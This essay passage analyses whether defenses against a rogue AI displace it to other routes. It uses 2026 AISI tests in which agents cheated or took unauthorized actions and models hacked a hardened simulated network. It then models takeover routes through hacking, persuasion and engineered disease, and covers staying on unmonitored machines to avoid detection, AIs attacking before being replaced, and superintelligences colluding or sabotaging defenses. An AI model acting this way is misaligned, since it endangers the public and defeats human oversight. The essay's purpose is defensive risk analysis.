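Sabotage is easiest when the missing defense is an idea nobody else has had, and harder when people already understand the defense. Engineers can measure how many particles an air filter removes and count how many buildings have one, even if they don't trust the AI that designed it. They would find it much harder to check an AI assistant meant to warn officials about manipulation.

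### Motive, knowledge and search

Offenders are most likely to move when they have a strong motive, know other methods and have opportunities nearby. A rogue AI with a long-term goal would have a lasting motive, because blocking one plan would leave the goal unmet.

Nobody has shown that today's AIs keep such goals for months. In several tests in 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that AI agents bypassed restrictions by cheating or taking unauthorized actions. An agent that does this to finish an assigned task may have no goal beyond the task, so these tests are better evidence about persistence over hours than about a lasting motive.

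There is more evidence about what AIs know and how well they search, mostly from simulated attacks on computer networks. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* described the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview, made by the company Anthropic, succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. A newer version of the same model succeeded in 6 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

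That network was small and weakly defended, and its designers had planted a way in. A later network, Zero Energy, had much stronger protection and no planted way in. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had broken in on every completed run, along paths that AISI had not intentionally created. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, never succeeded.

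This is fairly direct evidence about unlisted routes. Specialists had spent five months building and securing the network, and expected it to withstand every model released in 2026. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. They learned their way around the network in a matter of hours, much as a burglar has to learn his way around an unfamiliar neighborhood.

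GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts at the test, and the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Its true success rate could still be as low as about 78%, but a few failures would hardly matter at the median cost of $168, since a thousand attempts would cost $168,000. Anyone running a model can start it again after a failure, whereas a burglar may give up for the day after one setback.

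For hacking, knowledge and search both point toward displacement, probably more strongly than for any human attacker in the earlier cases. However, the models had some advantages in the test. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop them from helping with attacks, one Windows security feature was off, the software lacked the latest updates, and no security staff were there to respond. The NCSC's Peter Haigh warns that the test doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organization, or that it could evade a capable security team (Infosecurity Magazine, *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*). But AISI considers the results a minimum estimate of what the models can do (The Jakarta Post, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026).

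None of these tests measured how easily an AI could switch to something other than hacking. A model can read about thousands of laboratory methods, but it still needs a laboratory and a person or machine to do the work.

### When one success is enough

Suppose a rogue AI could take lasting control by hacking with a 50% chance of success, by persuasion with a 40% chance, or by engineering a disease with a 10% chance. It knows these figures and takes the route most likely to succeed. People first secure their computers, which lowers the chance for hacking to 5%. Then they make persuasion harder, which lowers its chance to 15%.

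The table shows the AI's overall chance of success with these three routes alone and with a fourth, unlisted route that has a 35% chance of success. In the one-try columns, the AI can't try again if it fails. In the other columns, it can try every route, and success on one doesn't depend on the rest.

| What people have defended | One try, listed routes | One try, plus the unlisted route | Every route tried, listed routes | Every route tried, plus the unlisted route |
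|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 50% | 73% | 82% |
| Hacking | 40% | 40% | 49% | 67% |
| Hacking and persuasion | 15% | 35% | 27% | 53% |

If the AI gets only one try, securing the computers lowers the chance that hacking succeeds by 45 percentage points but lowers the overall danger by only 10, because the AI turns to persuasion. Defending against persuasion as well leads people to believe the danger has fallen to 15%. If the unlisted route exists, the danger is actually 35%, and further work on hacking, persuasion or disease will not reduce it.

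The defenses still reduced the danger from 50% to 35%. But the defenders can't tell that they have reached the limit, so they could spend years reducing the estimated risk from 15% to 5% while the AI's best chance stayed at 35%.

An AI that can try every route is more dangerous, but defending a single route also helps more against it. Securing the computers lowers the danger from 73% to 49%, because the AI would have used that route along with the others. Viliam, a commenter on Kokotajlo's post, expects a superintelligence to combine several lines of attack and to arrange in advance for few people to have protection. If its methods succeeded or failed independently, its chances of success would be those in the last two columns.

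Whether the AI can keep trying depends on what happens when it fails. A burglar usually gets out of prison eventually, but developers who caught a rogue AI could shut it down or retrain it. An AI facing that risk might not attack at all, as Buterin hopes. Suppose it preferred its present position to any attack with less than a 30% chance of success. It would attack if nothing were defended and hold back if defenses cut its best chance to 15%, but the unlisted route would make an attack worthwhile again. Even if defenses deterred the AI, it might attack later when its odds improved.

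### Steps that many routes share

A defense at a necessary step also works against routes that nobody has listed. Suppose all four routes require the AI to obtain more computers, and a control on computers halves its chance of success on each. With one try, its best chance falls from 50% to 25%, whereas defending against hacking and persuasion separately lowered it only to 35%. All three defenses together would lower it to 17.5%.

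Obtaining computing hardware is plausibly a necessary step for a rogue AI, because it can't run without it. Buterin favors a treaty on the most advanced hardware, mainly to slow down risky AI development, and notes that technology for securing hardware could also help to verify such a treaty. But the AIs in *AI 2027* already have all the computers they need, because the company and the government trust them, so a control that stops escaped AIs from renting servers wouldn't stop them.

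People can also be wrong about which steps an attacker must take. The designers of Zero Energy meant attackers to take over the network's outer machines before reaching the protected ones inside. Help Net Security reports that a misconfigured router let the models skip that stage, so even a perfect defense of the outer machines would not have stopped them.

Arbital's answer to the problem of endless penalties is to list what an AI may do instead of what it may not. Network owners can apply the same idea by blocking every connection except those they need. The NCSC similarly tells organizations to take services off the internet if they don't have to be there. Fewer connections are also easier to watch. The router mistake in Zero Energy shows why someone also has to test whether the blocked connections are really closed.

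Clean indoor air blocks a necessary step in a narrower set of routes. It works against any disease that spreads through the air indoors, including one that nobody has designed yet, but not against diseases that spread in other ways. Similarly, programming languages that prevent memory errors protect software against attacks that rely on those errors, but not against other attacks.

Such broad defenses still need to be widely installed. If half of all transmission happens in buildings where clean air cuts it fourfold, total transmission falls to 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.625 of its old level, a 1.6-fold reduction. If those buildings account for 90% of transmission, the reduction is about 3.1-fold. Fitting only new buildings would extend coverage slowly, as fitting steering locks only to new cars did in Britain.

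Buterin would rather protect potential victims than have a single authority hunt for potential attackers, because a powerful AI could take over that authority's surveillance. Kokotajlo agrees that protection is better where it's possible, but points out that societies deal with murder mainly by catching murderers, since they can't give everyone body armor. He thinks the best strategy for superintelligence is to make sure the most powerful AIs are trustworthy.

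### Time to respond

A defense that an AI eventually gets around can still be useful if it gives people time to act. Kokotajlo fears that a trustworthy AI six months behind a hostile one would lose. He would feel better if several companies were within three months of the leader, but he expects making an AI trustworthy to set a company back by more than that. Davidson is less worried about a six-month lag, because building enough physical infrastructure for a takeover would take years.

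Measurements from 2026 partly support Kokotajlo, at least for hacking. AISI estimated in February that the length of hacking tasks that models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that pace, a model with a six-month lead could complete tasks about 2.4 times as long, and two models released after February were well above the trend. On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol always failed and GPT-6 Astra always succeeded, although they came out only a few months apart. But these models attacked a fixed network, so the results don't show how an AI would do against defenders using a slightly weaker AI.

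Some defenders would be further behind than others. AISI found in 2026 that two of the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed models at hacking. The gap was wider for most of 2025, at 6 to 10 months, but AISI cautions that open models may take longer to match the closed models' latest jump.

Davidson's argument is stronger for attacks that need robots and factories than for hacking. Slow construction also delays some defenses, since somebody has to install the filters and sensors. Buterin thinks this would be manageable, because a world that can cover its fields with factories by 2030 can also refit its buildings. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about AI, doubts that people would act in time even if they could. He asks why, before chatbots began causing delusions, nobody had built an AI to talk people out of them.

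Defenders of a network have only hours to stop an attack. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours, and GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4. A security team that needed ten hours to notice an intruder and another four to cut it off would stop at least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs, but not the fastest, which took just over five hours. The same team would typically cut off GPT-6 Astra more than a day before it finished.

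This assumes that the team could detect the intruder, which AISI hasn't yet shown either way. The April test didn't penalize models for actions that would have set off alarms, so they had no reason to avoid detection. A model trying to stay hidden might work more slowly, which would give defenders more time, or it might avoid the places they watch, for example by staying on a firewall that nobody monitors.

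An alarm also helps only if someone has the authority and means to act on it. The NCSC advises organizations to make sure they can isolate and restore a compromised system while keeping essential services running. If disconnecting a server would stop surgery, a hospital may hesitate until the attack is over.

### AIs near human ability

An AI about as capable as human experts would probably still need people to handle materials, rent buildings and operate machines, and any of those people could report it. Human experts could also check its work on defenses, which makes Davidson's comparison of two lists practical. Crime and terrorism are a reasonable guide to how such an AI would respond to defenses, except that it may be much better at hacking than at anything physical.

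Fixing software flaws one by one would then mostly redirect the AI, at least on networks that nobody is watching. Defenders would gain more from limiting connections, monitoring the ones that remain and being ready to disconnect a system quickly. If these measures pushed the AI away from hacking, which it does well and with little effort, and toward plans that needed human helpers, that displacement would be useful because those plans would be slower and harder to hide.

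Deterrence is less reliable. An AI that expected its developers to replace it within months might attack early, even with poor odds, because waiting would gain it nothing. Most such attempts would fail, and a failed attempt could reveal a route nobody had listed, which people could then defend before another AI tried it. In the example, however, they would have faced a 35% chance of disaster to learn about it.

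Several rogue AIs might also cooperate. Finnveden expects they would be motivated and able to, but Davidson asks why none of them would betray the others in return for a deal with people. With AIs at this level of ability, people might still be able to check whether the informer was telling the truth.

### Superintelligence

Against a superintelligence, people have much less reason to trust their list of routes. If the unlisted route in the example offered 90% instead of 35%, the danger would stay at 90% even after people defended against hacking and persuasion. Defending a necessary step would still help, but people would be relying on their judgment that no plan could avoid that step. Specialists got that kind of judgment wrong with Zero Energy, against models that were far from superintelligent.

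Buterin answers that defenders would have superintelligence too. He argues that if a hundred million copies of such an AI couldn't write secure software, it wouldn't be as powerful as *AI 2027* assumes. That is a good argument that secure software is possible, but the copies also have to be willing to write it for the people they might otherwise overthrow. If every superintelligence is hostile, they can cooperate with each other or sabotage the defenses. A deal with one of them may not help either. Thane Ruthenis, another commenter, argues that people couldn't enforce it, and that any tool the AI gave them to verify it would contain a hidden flaw.

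Defenses would therefore be most likely to stop a superintelligence if people also had a trustworthy AI of similar ability. Without one, defenses might force the superintelligence to take longer or choose a more visible plan, but it could also persuade people that nothing was wrong, which would waste the extra time. The defenses most likely to keep working are ones people build and test beforehand and can still check themselves, such as air filters and switches that physically disconnect a network. Even these can only block attacks that rely on indoor air or that network.
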